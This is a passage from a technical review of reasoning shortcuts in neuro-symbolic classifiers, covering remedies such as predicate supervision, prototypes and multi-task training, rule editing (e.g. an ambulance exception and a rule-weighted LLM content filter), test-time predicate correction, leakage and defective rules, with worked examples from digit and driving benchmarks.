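The most direct remedy is predicate supervision. People mark which predicates are true in some of the training images, and an extra loss term penalises predictions that disagree with these labels. If the annotations cover every combination of predicates, they rule out all but the correct reading. But the 21 yes-or-no predicates of BDD-OIA have about 2.1 million combinations, and a flexible network can fit the annotated ones while getting the rest wrong. Annotators can save work by starting with the predicates whose predictions are least certain. Marconato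 and colleagues report that this works better with the uncertainty estimates of BEARS than with those of an ordinary classifier.

In theory, a few annotations can be enough. In the task with even pairs and odd pairs of digits, annotating the digits 4 and 9 determines the other eight. For example, 4 + 6 = 10 gives the 6, 4 + 8 = 12 gives the 8, and 2 + 8 = 10 then gives the 2.

### Objectives that need no annotations

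A reconstruction penalty requires a second network to redraw the image from the predicates. If the first network labels both 2 and 5 as "4", the second lacks the information to draw the right digit. The penalty therefore discourages collapse, but it doesn't discourage swaps, because the second network can learn to draw a 5 whenever it receives a "0". In theory, reconstruction cuts the 36 readings of the even-and-odd task to the two one-to-one readings, only one of which is correct. In practice, the second network also needs details of the handwriting, and the variables that encode these details may also encode the digit's identity. Street scenes are also much harder to redraw than digits.

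Contrastive learning trains the network to give the same predicates for two altered copies of an image and different ones for different images. It is easier to train than reconstruction but, like reconstruction, does not prevent the network from swapping predicates. The alterations must not change the image's meaning. For example, mirroring a street scene would turn a left turn into a right turn.

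An entropy term rewards the network for using all values of a predicate equally often. It requires almost nothing extra, but it pushes the network towards predicting "pedestrian" in half of all scenes, however many contain a pedestrian. Smoothing keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1. This prevents fully confident shortcuts, but a network can still divide its probability between two readings that both lead to "stop". Smoothing also conflicts with training on annotations, which rewards confident answers.

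In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tried several of these remedies on the even-and-odd task, annotating only the digits 4 and 9. The table shows F1 scores for the predicates, from 0 to 100:

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Annotations | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
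| Annotations and reconstruction | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Annotations and entropy | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

The annotations should have removed every shortcut, but no method learned the digits from them alone. The semantic loss scored 21.5, about what a network would score by classifying only 4 and 9 correctly. The other networks scored near zero, so they misclassified even the annotated digits. Apparently they had learned a wrong mapping from images to digits that the annotations were too weak to change.

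### Processing objects separately

All these networks already process each digit separately. This eliminated shortcuts when the data contained every pair of digits, but it is not enough to eliminate them when most pairs are missing.

In a street scene, a detector first has to find the objects, and it makes mistakes. A network that then receives one bounding box at a time can still label every pedestrian a red light. Having the detector also supply each object's type prevents this, but then the predicates get their meaning from the annotations used to train the detector.

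### Extra rules

An engineer could add the rule that a light is never red and green at once. A network whose red-light predicate fires on pedestrians would break this rule when someone crosses in front of a green light. But the driving example doesn't tie the green-light predicate to actual green lights, so the network can satisfy the rule by never reporting a green light.

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, observed this kind of evasion. They removed all labels for the digit 6 and added a rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when rotated by 180 degrees. A network trained with the semantic loss satisfied the rule by never classifying a rotated image as a 9, and it recognised none of the 6s. Takemura and Inoue's method, which encodes the rules as a matrix, recognised 92.3% of them. When they removed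 the labels for 9 instead, it recognised 65.6% of the 9s.

They also tested whether more rules help. Using only the digits 0 to 4, they began with four equations (0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6), then added others together with matching images. NeurASP, which combines a network with answer set programming, took part in two versions. One listed the digit pair behind each sum and the other used ordinary addition. These are the percentages of digits that each system read correctly:

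| Added equations | Matrix method | NeurASP, listed pairs | NeurASP, addition | Semantic loss | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 | 41.1 | 41.0 | 19.1 | 0.2 |
| 0 + 2 | 68.3 | 97.4 | 41.1 | 19.1 | 0.2 |
| 0 + 2, 0 + 3 | 80.1 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 19.4 | 0.2 |
| 0 + 2, 0 + 4 | 81.8 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 23.2 | 0.2 |
| All three | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 27.1 | 0.2 |

In the standard test set, 0s and 1s make up 41% of the images of these five digits, so the networks in the first row that scored 41% probably classified those two digits correctly and the other three incorrectly. The equation 0 + 2 = 2 is enough to rule out every incorrect labeling, because it fixes the 2, and the original equations then fix the 3 and the 4. Any gains after that come from easier training, not from fewer shortcuts.

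The matrix method's rules also provide more information than ordinary addition would. Under one rule, a sum of 5 means that the first image is a 2 and the second a 3, so the label identifies both digits. Such information can greatly affect accuracy. With one added equation, the version of NeurASP that lists the pairs reached 97.4%, compared with 41.1% for the version that doesn't.

DeepProbLog's score shows that it failed to learn its training labels, so the score isn't evidence of a shortcut. A network can only get 0 + 0 = 0 right by reading 0 correctly, and DeepProbLog misread nearly every digit.

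### Training on several tasks at once

Engineers cannot edit some rules, such as addition. They can instead train one network on several tasks that share its predicates, which has the same effect as joining the tasks' rules with "and". Each task needs its own labels, and some combinations are much more useful than others.

Suppose the training data contain a 4 next to a 5 and a 3 next to a 2. If the only labels are the sums, 9 and 5, the network could read the second pair as 1 and 4. Adding a label for whether the first digit is larger excludes this reading, but the network can still read the first pair as 3 and 6 and the second as 4 and 1. Products are more informative, since only 4 and 5 have a sum of 9 and a product of 20.

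Learning both sums and products does not rule out every unintended reading of these two pairs. Neither operation depends on the order of the digits, so the network could still exchange 4 with 5 or 2 with 3, although Marconato and colleagues write that only the intended reading gives both the right sums and the right products. Takemura and colleagues trace independent swaps like these to constraints that leave groups of predicates unconnected. Pairs that share digits prevent such swaps, and the three pairs in the 2023 experiment did share digits. Learning only their sums had given predicate scores of zero, but learning sums and products together gave all three methods scores between 98.3 and 99.8.

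For the driving task, a suitable second task would treat pedestrians and red lights differently. Driving an ambulance, which may pass red lights but must stop for people, would work if someone labelled enough emergency scenes.

### Prototypes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tie each predicate value to a few annotated examples. The network turns every image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the average embedding of the examples for a value is its prototype. If d_c is the squared distance from a new image to the prototype for value c, then

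p(c) = e^(−d_c) / Σ e^(−d)

where the sum runs over all the values. An image at squared distance 1 from the prototype for 3 and 4 from the one for 8, with the others far away, is a 3 with a probability of about 0.95.

Training still uses the rules, but the distances determine how strongly the rules affect each value. For a picture of a dog, for example, the semantic loss acts on "dog", "cat", "duck" and "shark" with strengths of about 2.0, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.0005. In an ordinary network, all four strengths are about 1.0, so the loss does not favour the animal that the picture resembles.

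Andolfi and Giunchiglia compared DeepProbLog with and without prototypes. They also tried pretraining an ordinary network on the annotated images, with more than 150 altered copies added in the first two tasks. These are F1 scores for the predicates, from 0 to 1:

| Task | Annotated images | Labels only | Pretraining | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd pairs | One per digit | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
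| Coloured shapes | One per predicate value | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| BDD-OIA | 126 frames | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

On the shapes, pretraining worked almost as well as prototypes. The prototype score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one value had no examples and to 0.42 when two had none.

There is also a proof that one example per value can remove as many shortcuts as annotating every image, provided that images with different values already form separate clusters in the embedding space. Images of digits readily do, but street scenes may not, because one scene can contain a pedestrian, a red light and a parked car.

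### Soft grounding

Prototypes normally require a differentiable loss written for each task. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) replaces this loss with a list of valid predicate combinations that a program prepares before training. For two digits that sum to 10, the list contains nine pairs, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1. The program scores a selection of these pairs by how well they match the prototypes and trains the network towards a weighted average. If the pair 3 and 7 has a probability of 0.06, the pair 2 and 8 has 0.02, and the rest have almost none, these two pairs get weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Lowering a setting called the temperature widens the gap between the weights, for example to 0.9 and 0.1.

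When the temperature is 1 and the selection includes every valid pair, this changes the network exactly as the semantic loss would. The list makes the method faster and easier to apply to new tasks, but the network still learns what a 3 looks like from the annotated images.

With one annotated image per digit, the method read 96.4% of digits correctly on the even-and-odd task, compared with 27.3% for an earlier form of soft grounding without prototypes. On small Sudoku boards, the figures were 98.6% and 31.8%. Galván-López and colleagues reran Andolfi and Giunchiglia's prototypes with the semantic loss on the even-and-odd task. Some runs still learned shortcuts, so accuracy averaged 85.4% instead of the original 98%, with a standard deviation of 17 points.

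In Galván-López and colleagues' results, keeping only one candidate combination hurt their method more than removing the prototype guidance, although they call removing the guidance the most damaging change. The F1 score for judging whether Sudoku boards were valid fell from 88.5 to 2.7 with only one combination, and to 32.0 without the guidance.

### From digits to driving

The following ratings come from Marconato and colleagues' overview, which counts a remedy as successful only if it prevents all shortcuts:

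| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost | What can survive | Digit tasks | BDD-OIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate supervision | Objective | Annotations | Errors on unannotated combinations | Yes | No |
| Extra rules | Rules | Expert time | Readings the new rules allow | Not rated | Not rated |
| Several tasks | Rules | Labels for each task | Readings that fit every task | Yes | Not rated |
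| Prototypes | Objective | A few annotations | Predicates that do not form clusters | Yes | No |
| Abductive learning | Objective | A search per example | Wrong guesses that fit the label | Yes | No |
| Reconstruction | Objective | A second network | Swapped names | Yes | Not rated |
| Contrastive learning | Objective | Suitable alterations | Swapped names | Not rated | Not rated |
| Entropy | Objective | Very low | Swapped names | Not rated | No |
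| Smoothing | Objective | Very low | Mixtures of readings | Not rated | Not rated |
| Separate processing | Architecture | Locating the objects | Consistent misreadings | Not rated | Not rated |

A "yes" for digits is a best case. Reconstruction has one, although it had no effect by itself on the even and odd pairs.

No remedy has a "yes" for the driving data. In the 2023 experiment, DeepProbLog's predicate score rose from 39.4 to 48.1 with entropy alone, 60.5 with annotations alone, and 61.7 with both. In the later experiment, prototypes raised the score from 0.08 to 0.16, but the results varied so much between runs that this gain is uncertain. The drop in collapse, from 0.82 to 0.35, was clearer. The two experiments' starting scores differ so much that only comparisons within each experiment are meaningful.

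The newer methods have not changed this. Galván-López and colleagues leave BDD-OIA to future work, and Takemura and Inoue tested only digits.

### Annotations from pretrained models

A pretrained vision-language model can annotate images much more cheaply than people can. Some systems prompt the model for a yes-or-no answer on whether a predicate is present. Others use CLIP to score how similar an image is to a description such as "a red traffic light".

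Debole and colleagues found in 2025 that the annotations can differ noticeably from human ones, even when experts have written the descriptions of the predicates. Random errors partly cancel out over many images, but if the model regularly labeled brake lights as red traffic lights, the classifier would learn the same mistake. Debole and colleagues also warn that an accurate predicate can encode unrelated information. In their example, "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the classifier predict a person's sex.

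In 2026, Debole and colleagues improved predicates by combining a pretrained model with human annotations for only 1% of the data. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, predicts the predicates of a new image from human-annotated images with similar embeddings. Its predictions are better than the pretrained model's own annotations, so the pretrained model apparently groups similar images fairly well even when it labels their contents wrongly. The classifiers in this study learn from data how to combine the predicates, so the result may not carry over to classifiers with fixed rules.

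### Naming predicates after training

Engineers can also let the network learn its predicates first, then use annotated images to find out what each one detects. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) contrasts this with methods that fix the names before training. The method in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) matches each learned variable to a name and fits a separate conversion for each pair.

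Renaming the predicates works if the network has only swapped "pedestrian" and "red light", because swapping the names back corrects every explanation. But if one predicate fires on both pedestrians and red lights, no new name can separate them. Some networks trained on the even-and-odd task used only three of the ten digits, so even the best renaming would get at most three digits right.

A network can still give predicates the wrong meanings even if it uses different outputs for different scenes. Suppose it reports both predicates for a pedestrian alone, "pedestrian" for a red light alone, and "red light" when both are present. The car stops correctly in all three cases. The "red light" predicate is a perfect pedestrian detector, but "pedestrian" fires when exactly one of the two is present, so no renaming turns it into a red-light detector. There are six ways to assign the three stopping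 combinations to these three scenes, and renaming can recover the correct predicates in only two. For the other four, someone would need annotated images of each combination to build a table that translates whole combinations into the correct ones.

Renaming complements reconstruction, contrastive learning and entropy, which discourage collapse but do not correct swapped names. Marconato and colleagues recommend using them in that order.

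### What the rules contribute to the meaning

The argument for rule-based classifiers requires each predicate to have the meaning its name suggests. On the even-and-odd task, DeepProbLog's predicate score rose from 0.04 to 0.96 when it was given ten annotated images and an architecture that compares new images with them. The rule and the sums stayed the same, so the added images and architecture, not the rule, connected the predicate names to the digits.

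Andolfi and Giunchiglia found that networks with prototypes became more stable as they received more pairs labelled only with their sum. The annotated images gave the names an approximate meaning, which the rule and the unannotated data then refined.

An auditor who wants to know why "red light" should mean red light therefore has to examine the annotations and the architecture as well as the rules. People can review annotations before training, as they can rules. The 126 driving frames contain 2,646 yes-or-no marks, few enough for one person to check. In BDD-OIA, the networks learned to copy the annotators' omissions for left turns, although the rule for left turns had not changed.

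## Changing rules and correcting predicates after training

People can try to control a trained classifier by forbidding an output, replacing a rule without retraining the network, or overriding a predicate's value by hand. How well each method works depends largely on whether it relies on something the network has to detect.

### Forbidding an output

The rules that Marconato and colleagues used for the BDD-OIA driving data include "if the car should stop, it should not move forward". Stopping and moving forward are both outputs of the classifier, so a layer that enforces this rule prevents the classifier from predicting both at once, whatever the network has learned. Engineers can rule out left turns on a particular road with the same certainty.

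The rule "If there is a pedestrian, do not move forward" is different because its condition depends on what is in the image. The layer can only enforce "if the pedestrian predicate fires, do not move forward", so the car can still hit people whom the network fails to detect. Engineers could avoid relying on detection by forbidding "move forward" altogether, but this would prevent the car from driving forward even when the road is clear.

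A classifier does not need to detect a condition that a reliable source supplies. For example, if a rule applies only while a siren is on, the classifier can read the siren's state directly from its switch.

### The ambulance

Marconato and colleagues illustrate rule replacement with an ambulance that reuses the predicates of an ordinary car. In an emergency it may cross a red light, provided that nobody is in the road. The old rule, (Pedestrian ∨ Red) ↔ Stop, becomes

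(Pedestrian ∨ (Red ∧ ¬Emergency)) ↔ Stop

Suppose that a switch sets "Emergency" and that nobody retrains the network. The table shows what the ambulance does in an emergency with correct predicates and with two shortcuts described earlier, swapped names and a red-light predicate that fires for everything:

| Scene | Right decision | Correct predicates | Names swapped | One predicate for everything |
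|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Go | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop | **Go** | **Go** |
| Red light only | Go | Go | **Stop** | Go |
| Both | Stop | Stop | Stop | **Go** |

Under the old rule, all three networks made the right decision in every scene. Under the new one, the network with swapped names waits at red lights on empty roads and drives at pedestrians. The network with a single working predicate never stops. The inference layer applies the new rule correctly each time, so every output is logically valid.

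The same happens with probabilities. Suppose an image shows a pedestrian and no traffic light, and the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to red light and 0.2 to pedestrian. The old rule then gives "stop" a probability of 0.92, while the new rule gives it 0.2.

Not every edit exposes a shortcut. If α is the network's remapping of the predicates and β′ derives the label by the new rule, the edit works as intended when

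β′(α(g)) = β′(g)

for every combination g in the new task. Adding fallen trees to the reasons for stopping passes this test for both faulty networks, as long as they detect the trees, because the rule still treats pedestrians and red lights alike. Engineers who tried that edit first might wrongly conclude that they could edit the rules freely. The emergency exception that Bortolotti and colleagues used as a test is more revealing, because it treats the two differently.

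The exception is also easy to write incorrectly. In a footnote to their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues give the combined rule as (alarm → K₁) ∧ (¬alarm → K₂), where K₁ is the ordinary rule and K₂ is "if there is an emergency and no pedestrian, go". If the alarm signals an emergency, K₁ and K₂ are in each other's places. The ambulance would have to obey red lights during emergencies, and no rule would constrain it the rest of the time. Swapping K₁ and K₂ would not be enough, because K₂ does not require the ambulance to stop for a pedestrian.

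### Reusing predicates in a series of tasks

A network that learns one task after another tends to lose what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is replay, storing a few old examples and mixing them into later training. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether fixed rules also help.

Their first experiment divided the sums of two handwritten digits into nine tasks, starting with sums of 0 and 1 and ending with 16 and 17. These data allow no reasoning shortcuts. After the last task, DeepProbLog got 6.9% of the sums right across all nine tasks without replay, and 68.3% with DER, a replay method that also stores the old network's scores for each example. Training never changes DeepProbLog's addition rule, so forgetting can affect only its digit reader. A concept bottleneck model, which has to learn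 addition from the data, reached only 18.6% with DER, even though it had predicate annotations for 10% of the examples and DeepProbLog had none. Both models scored about 96% when trained on all the tasks at once.

Replay does not prevent shortcuts, so Marconato and colleagues developed concept rehearsal, which they call COOL. It stores the old network's predicate probabilities for the replayed images and penalises the new network for departing from them. They prove that if the old network did well on earlier tasks and the new network's predicate probabilities stay close to the old ones, the new network also does well on those tasks, whatever their rules. But rehearsal only preserves the predicates' existing meanings, so COOL also uses a few annotated examples to establish the right ones.

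They compared DER and COOL on two series of tasks that do allow shortcuts. One has a task with four sums of even digits, then a task with sums of odd digits. In the other, the classifier decides whether two objects have the same colour or shape, and each of five tasks introduces two new colours and two new shapes. The last column gives the share of correct labels on combinations that never occurred in training, such as an even digit plus an odd one:

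| Series | Annotated | Method | Labels (%) | Predicates (%) | New combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | None | DER | 41.4 | 19.6 | 7.9 |
| Digits | None | COOL | 38.8 | 24.1 | 4.9 |
| Digits | 1% | DER | 76.2 | 49.3 | 7.3 |
| Digits | 1% | COOL | 67.9 | 77.7 | 53.2 |
| Objects | None | DER | 77.7 | 7.7 | 27.5 |
| Objects | None | COOL | 70.7 | 8.5 | 25.6 |
| Objects | 1% | DER | 73.3 | 19.1 | 24.9 |
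| Objects | 1% | COOL | 83.2 | 85.9 | 91.1 |

Annotating 1% of the data meant about 30 examples per task for the digits and 12 for the objects. COOL did no better than DER without annotations. With them, DER still had a higher label score than COOL on the digits, but it failed on new combinations.

The right answer for every new combination of objects is "different colour and shape", so a classifier that always gave this answer would score 100%. This makes the 91.1% less impressive. DER's 24.9% is more informative, because it means the network predicted a match in about three quarters of the pairs that had none.

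These experiments also provide more evidence about reusing predicates than about replacing rules. Marconato and colleagues define a problem in which the rules can change between tasks, but each of their three series keeps one rule throughout and changes only the data.

### Comparing fairness rules

Kestel and Kern (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Architectures for Algorithmic Fairness*, suggest adding and removing logical constraints before deployment to compare how a predictor behaves under different definitions of fairness. This is useful because the definitions conflict. Suppose that 60 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 40 of 100 in another. A perfect predictor approves exactly these people, so its error rates are zero in both groups, but its approval rates differ. To approve 50 in each group, it has to reject ten people in the first group who would repay and approve ten in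 the second who would not, which makes the false positive and false negative rates unequal between the groups.

Kestel and Kern assume that the data record each person's group, so the predictor does not have to detect it. A constraint on groups therefore avoids the problem that arose with the ambulance.

There is little evidence on how well this works in practice. Kestel and Kern know of only four works that explicitly use neuro-symbolic models to reduce bias. Some of these use Logic Tensor Networks and train the model towards a chosen constraint, so trying another constraint requires retraining.

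### Rules in content filters

Content filters for language models often give a text separate scores for several categories of harm. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) combines these scores through rules. Some rules connect a category to the final decision, as in "self-harm implies unsafe", and others connect a narrow category to a broader one.

Each rule has a weight w. For every combination of true and false values for the categories and "unsafe", the program calculates a probability from the classifiers' scores. It then multiplies that probability by eʷ for each rule the combination obeys. The final probability of "unsafe" is the sum of the results for combinations in which "unsafe" is true, divided by the sum for all combinations.

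Editing the rules shifts a probability in the intended direction, but whether this changes the decision depends on the weight, the threshold and the other scores. Suppose a text scores 0.6 for self-harm and 0.5 for "unsafe", and the only rule is "self-harm implies unsafe" with a weight of 2. The rule raises the probability of "unsafe" from 0.5 to 0.68, and even an infinite weight would raise it only to 0.71. A filter that blocks texts above 0.8 would therefore allow this text with or without the rule, and one that blocks texts above 0.4 would block it either way.

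The rules improve classification. R²-Guard's area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.869 over six datasets, compared with 0.816 for an ensemble that took the highest score from the same category classifiers. The gain therefore comes from how R²-Guard combines the scores.

The evidence on editing is weaker. Kang and Li write that the filter can adapt to new categories by "simply editing the reasoning graph". They added hate, sexual content, harassment and violence one at a time, and the filter performed well on the categories added so far. But each category came with its own trained classifier as well as new rules, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the rules. A direct test would keep the classifiers fixed, change one rule, and count the intended and unintended changes in the filter's decisions.

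### Overriding predicates

A person can also correct the predicates for a single input without changing the rules. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) calls this test-time intervention. The person replaces a predicted value with the true one, and the model recomputes the label.

Koh and colleagues tested this on knee X-rays, which the model graded for arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3 using ten clinical features, such as bone spurs. Replacing two of the ten predicted features with radiologists' readings reduced the root-mean-square error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. On photos of 200 bird species, accuracy also improved substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of attributes. They corrected the groups in random order, so many of the corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird in the photo.

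A program made all these corrections by looking up the recorded values. Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic because they assumed that experts never misidentify an attribute and that all birds of a species share the same attributes. Real users may also never intervene, like most of the blackjack players in Furby and colleagues' study.

How a model was trained affected how well corrections worked. After all ten X-ray features were corrected, the most accurate model was one whose second part had learned to grade from the true features instead of the predicted ones. Without corrections, this model did slightly worse than the others. In another model, whose training gave little weight to the features, correcting them slightly increased the error.

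### Leakage

Later researchers attribute many such failures to leakage, in which a predicate carries information beyond the concept it is named for. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from features of a biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the features. The model may therefore learn to encode signs of spread in its value for the grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then also erases the information about spread.

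Parisini and colleagues also trained models on a task with two predicates, where the label is true if at least one predicate is true. The driving rule has the same form. When training gave little weight to the predicate annotations, the output for the first predicate resembled the label more closely than it resembled the predicate. This is similar to a red-light predicate that fires for both red lights and pedestrians, although the predicates in this experiment had annotations.

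One sign of leakage is that a model is more accurate than its predicates should allow. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the model's accuracy above that of the best possible predictor using the true predicates. If that predictor would reach 80% and the model reaches 90%, the extra ten points must come from information outside the true predicates.

Another test is to enter wrong predicate values on purpose. In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), the model that appeared to rely more on its predicates gained more from correct overrides and lost more from incorrect ones. If setting every predicate to a wrong value hardly changes the label, the model is getting its answer some other way, and correcting the predicates will not help much.

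Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that leakage can be harmless. If the predicates do not fully determine the label, a model needs additional information to be accurate. Corrections can still work if they leave this information in place and training rewards the model for good answers after corrections.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, reply that people usually correct only a few predicates. They trained bird classifiers on 80 different sets of 50 attributes and simulated 512 orders of correction. When training rewarded good answers after all 50 corrections, the fully corrected models did slightly better on average than the uncorrected ones. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss at some point rose above its level before the first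 correction. Penalizing every correction that raised the loss reduced this figure to 51.4%.

The 91.2% counts any increase in loss, however small. At the worst point, the average loss had risen by only 0.0054 without the penalty and 0.0004 with it. Harm was more common when the chosen attributes left out more of what distinguishes the species.

Engineers can also limit how much information the predicates carry. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), a penalty on this information made accuracy rise steadily with each corrected group. Models that round every predicate to yes or no can leak much less information, but their accuracy started far lower and improved slowly over the first few corrections.

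### Which predicates to correct

Even with a fixed rule, correcting a predicate can make the decision worse. Suppose again that the image shows a pedestrian and no traffic light, and that the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian. The car stops, but the explanation is wrong. If a person corrects only the red light, the probability of "stop" falls from 0.92 to 0.2 and the car drives on. If the person corrects the pedestrian first, the probability rises to 1 and stays there after the red light is corrected.

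The order of corrections therefore matters. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares random order with choosing the most uncertain predicate, whose probability is closest to 0.5, and with choosing the predicate whose true value is expected to reduce uncertainty about the label the most. For one of the models tested on bird photos, accuracy after five corrections was 76.1% in random order, 84.4% when choosing by expected information about the label, and 87.9% when choosing the most uncertain predicate. On CIFAR-10, a collection of everyday images, accuracy was 67.4% in random order, 78.7% when choosing by expected information, and 71.4% when choosing the most uncertain predicate.

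*Measuring What Matters* (2026) also takes into account the cost of checking. Each predicate gets the score

q(1 − q) × |h₁ − h₀| / c

where q is its predicted probability, h₁ and h₀ are the probabilities of the label if the predicate is true or false, and c is the cost of checking it. A person checks the predicate with the highest score, and the program then recalculates the rest.

If each check takes one unit of effort, the red light scores 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072 and the pedestrian scores 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016. The person checks for the red light first and finds none. The pedestrian's score then rises to 0.16, and the second check finds the pedestrian, so the car stops. If there is time for only one check, the car drives on. Checking the most uncertain predicate first would have found the pedestrian on the first check, since 0.2 is closer to 0.5 than 0.9 is. The more sophisticated method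 does worse here because it relies on the network's estimate that a pedestrian is unlikely.

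## Incomplete and mistaken rules

The argument for rule-based classifiers assumes that the rules are true and cover the cases that matter. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, call this "extremely difficult, if not impossible, to achieve" for most real tasks.

### Four defects

A set of rules can lack a rule or a predicate, have exceptions, or contradict the training labels. The effect depends on whether the constraint is hard or soft:

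| Defect | Driving example | Hard constraint | Soft constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | No rule forbids red and green together | The contradictory output remains possible | The contradictory output carries no penalty |
| Missing predicate | An ambulance is crossing, and no predicate detects ambulances | The car stops only if another predicate fires wrongly | A network that predicts the decision directly can learn to stop |
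| Exceptions | A police officer waves cars through a red light | The car goes only if the network misses the red light | A confident network can still output "red light" and "go" |
| Contradicted labels | Annotators sometimes mark one light as both red and green | The annotated output has probability zero, so its loss is infinite | Each contradiction adds a limited amount to the loss |

A missing rule is hard to notice because a count of violations covers only the listed rules. *NeSySpec* (Basciano, Antenori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Logic Tensor Network that checks aircraft specifications against twelve physical relations, for instance between an aircraft's masses. In one set of deliberately altered records, about a third broke none of the twelve. No relation used the aircraft's ceiling, so a false ceiling could not break any. A relation also cannot be checked if a field it needs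 is blank. About 74% of falsified records passed the check when all fields were filled in, and 96% passed when the falsifier could leave up to two blank.

When a rule contradicts the labels, either the rule has exceptions or the labels are wrong. ROAD-R removed such rules instead of correcting the labels.

### The completeness assumption

The theory of reasoning shortcuts assumes that the predicates and rules contain everything that determines the label. Marconato and colleagues call this completeness and write it as

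p(x, g, y) = p(y | g; K) × p(g | x) × p(x)

where x is the image, g the true predicates, y the label and K the rules. The first factor, which determines the label, does not contain x. Marconato and colleagues note that all the theoretical work on shortcuts relies on this assumption, and that it holds for every task in the rsbench suite but not for every practical task.

Song and Hoehndorf tested how closely real driving data follow a stop rule. They applied the rule to the human annotations of six BDD-OIA predicates, and the results matched the recorded decisions in 97.1% of cases. The other 2.9% could be annotation errors, exceptions, or reasons for stopping that none of the predicates cover.

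In the earlier example, an ambulance is crossing, there is no pedestrian or red light, and the label is "stop". If "pedestrian" and "red light" each have a probability of 0.01, DeepProbLog gives "stop" a probability of only about 0.02, for a loss of 3.9. Training reduces this loss by raising one of the two probabilities, so "red light" may come to mean "red light or ambulance".

Annotating the predicates does not fully resolve the conflict. Let s be the network's probability that neither a pedestrian nor a red light is present. If the label and the annotations have equal weight, their combined loss on this image is −log(1 − s) − log s, which is lowest at s = 0.5. A network that can recognise such scenes therefore learns to give "stop" a probability of 0.5, and its predicates are still partly wrong.

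An engineer could make the rule formally complete by adding an "other reason" predicate. But unless someone annotates that predicate, the network can predict it for every stop, and the rule no longer constrains anything. A network trained with the semantic loss can learn to stop for the ambulance because it predicts the decision separately. The car then makes the right decision, but nobody can trace the decision to a listed reason.

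### When enforcing a rule stops paying

When a rule has exceptions, enforcing it can correct some errors but introduce others. Suppose a classifier with annotated outputs handles 1,000 cases, and the true answer breaks the rule in 20 of them. Without the rule, the classifier gets 19 of these exceptions right, but it also makes 40 errors that break the rule. Repairing its outputs to follow the rule would correct 20 of those errors but change the 19 exceptions it had right to wrong answers. The repaired classifier would never break the rule, but it would be wrong on all 20 exceptions.

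In general, enforcing a rule improves accuracy if

r × W > A

where W is the number of errors that break the rule, r is the share of them that repair corrects, and A is the number of exceptions that the classifier gets right without the rule. In the example, r has to be above 19/40, or 47.5%.

Repair often does worse than that. In Buleshnyi and colleagues' tests with two rules per output, it corrected only about 37% of the outputs that broke a rule. At that rate, repair in the example would gain about 15 right answers and lose 19.

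Their rules had no exceptions. If the true answer had broken the rules in about 4% of cases, and the network had got those cases right, the gain of 3.9 percentage points would have disappeared. The more accurate the network, the fewer exceptions a hard rule can have before it stops helping. With 16,000 training examples, exceptions in 1.7% of cases would have been enough to cancel the gain.

Soft rules can tolerate more exceptions. Wang, He and colleagues (2023) prove in *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* that weighing a rule against the network's scores at output can reduce a model's expected error if and only if the model breaks the rule more often than the true labels do. In the example, the model breaks the rule in 59 cases and the true labels break it in 20, so a soft rule can help considerably, even though a hard rule improves the result by only one case.

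For the logarithmic loss, a short calculation shows why. Multiply the probability of every output that breaks the rule by e^(−μ), then rescale. As the weight μ rises from zero, the average loss initially changes at the rate

(violation rate of the true labels) − (violation rate of the model)

so it falls only if the model's rate is higher. The best weight is the one at which the adjusted model breaks the rule exactly as often as the true labels. If the model gave rule-breaking outputs a probability of 5.9% in every case, that weight would be about 1.1, which cuts the odds of such an output to a third.

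With this weight, the network can still output an exception to the rule if it is confident enough. If it gives "red light, go" a probability of 0.95 and "red light, stop" the remaining 0.05, the adjusted probability of "go" is 0.86. If it gives "go" only 0.60, the adjusted probability is 0.33, and the output changes to "stop". A hard rule would change the output to "stop" in both cases.

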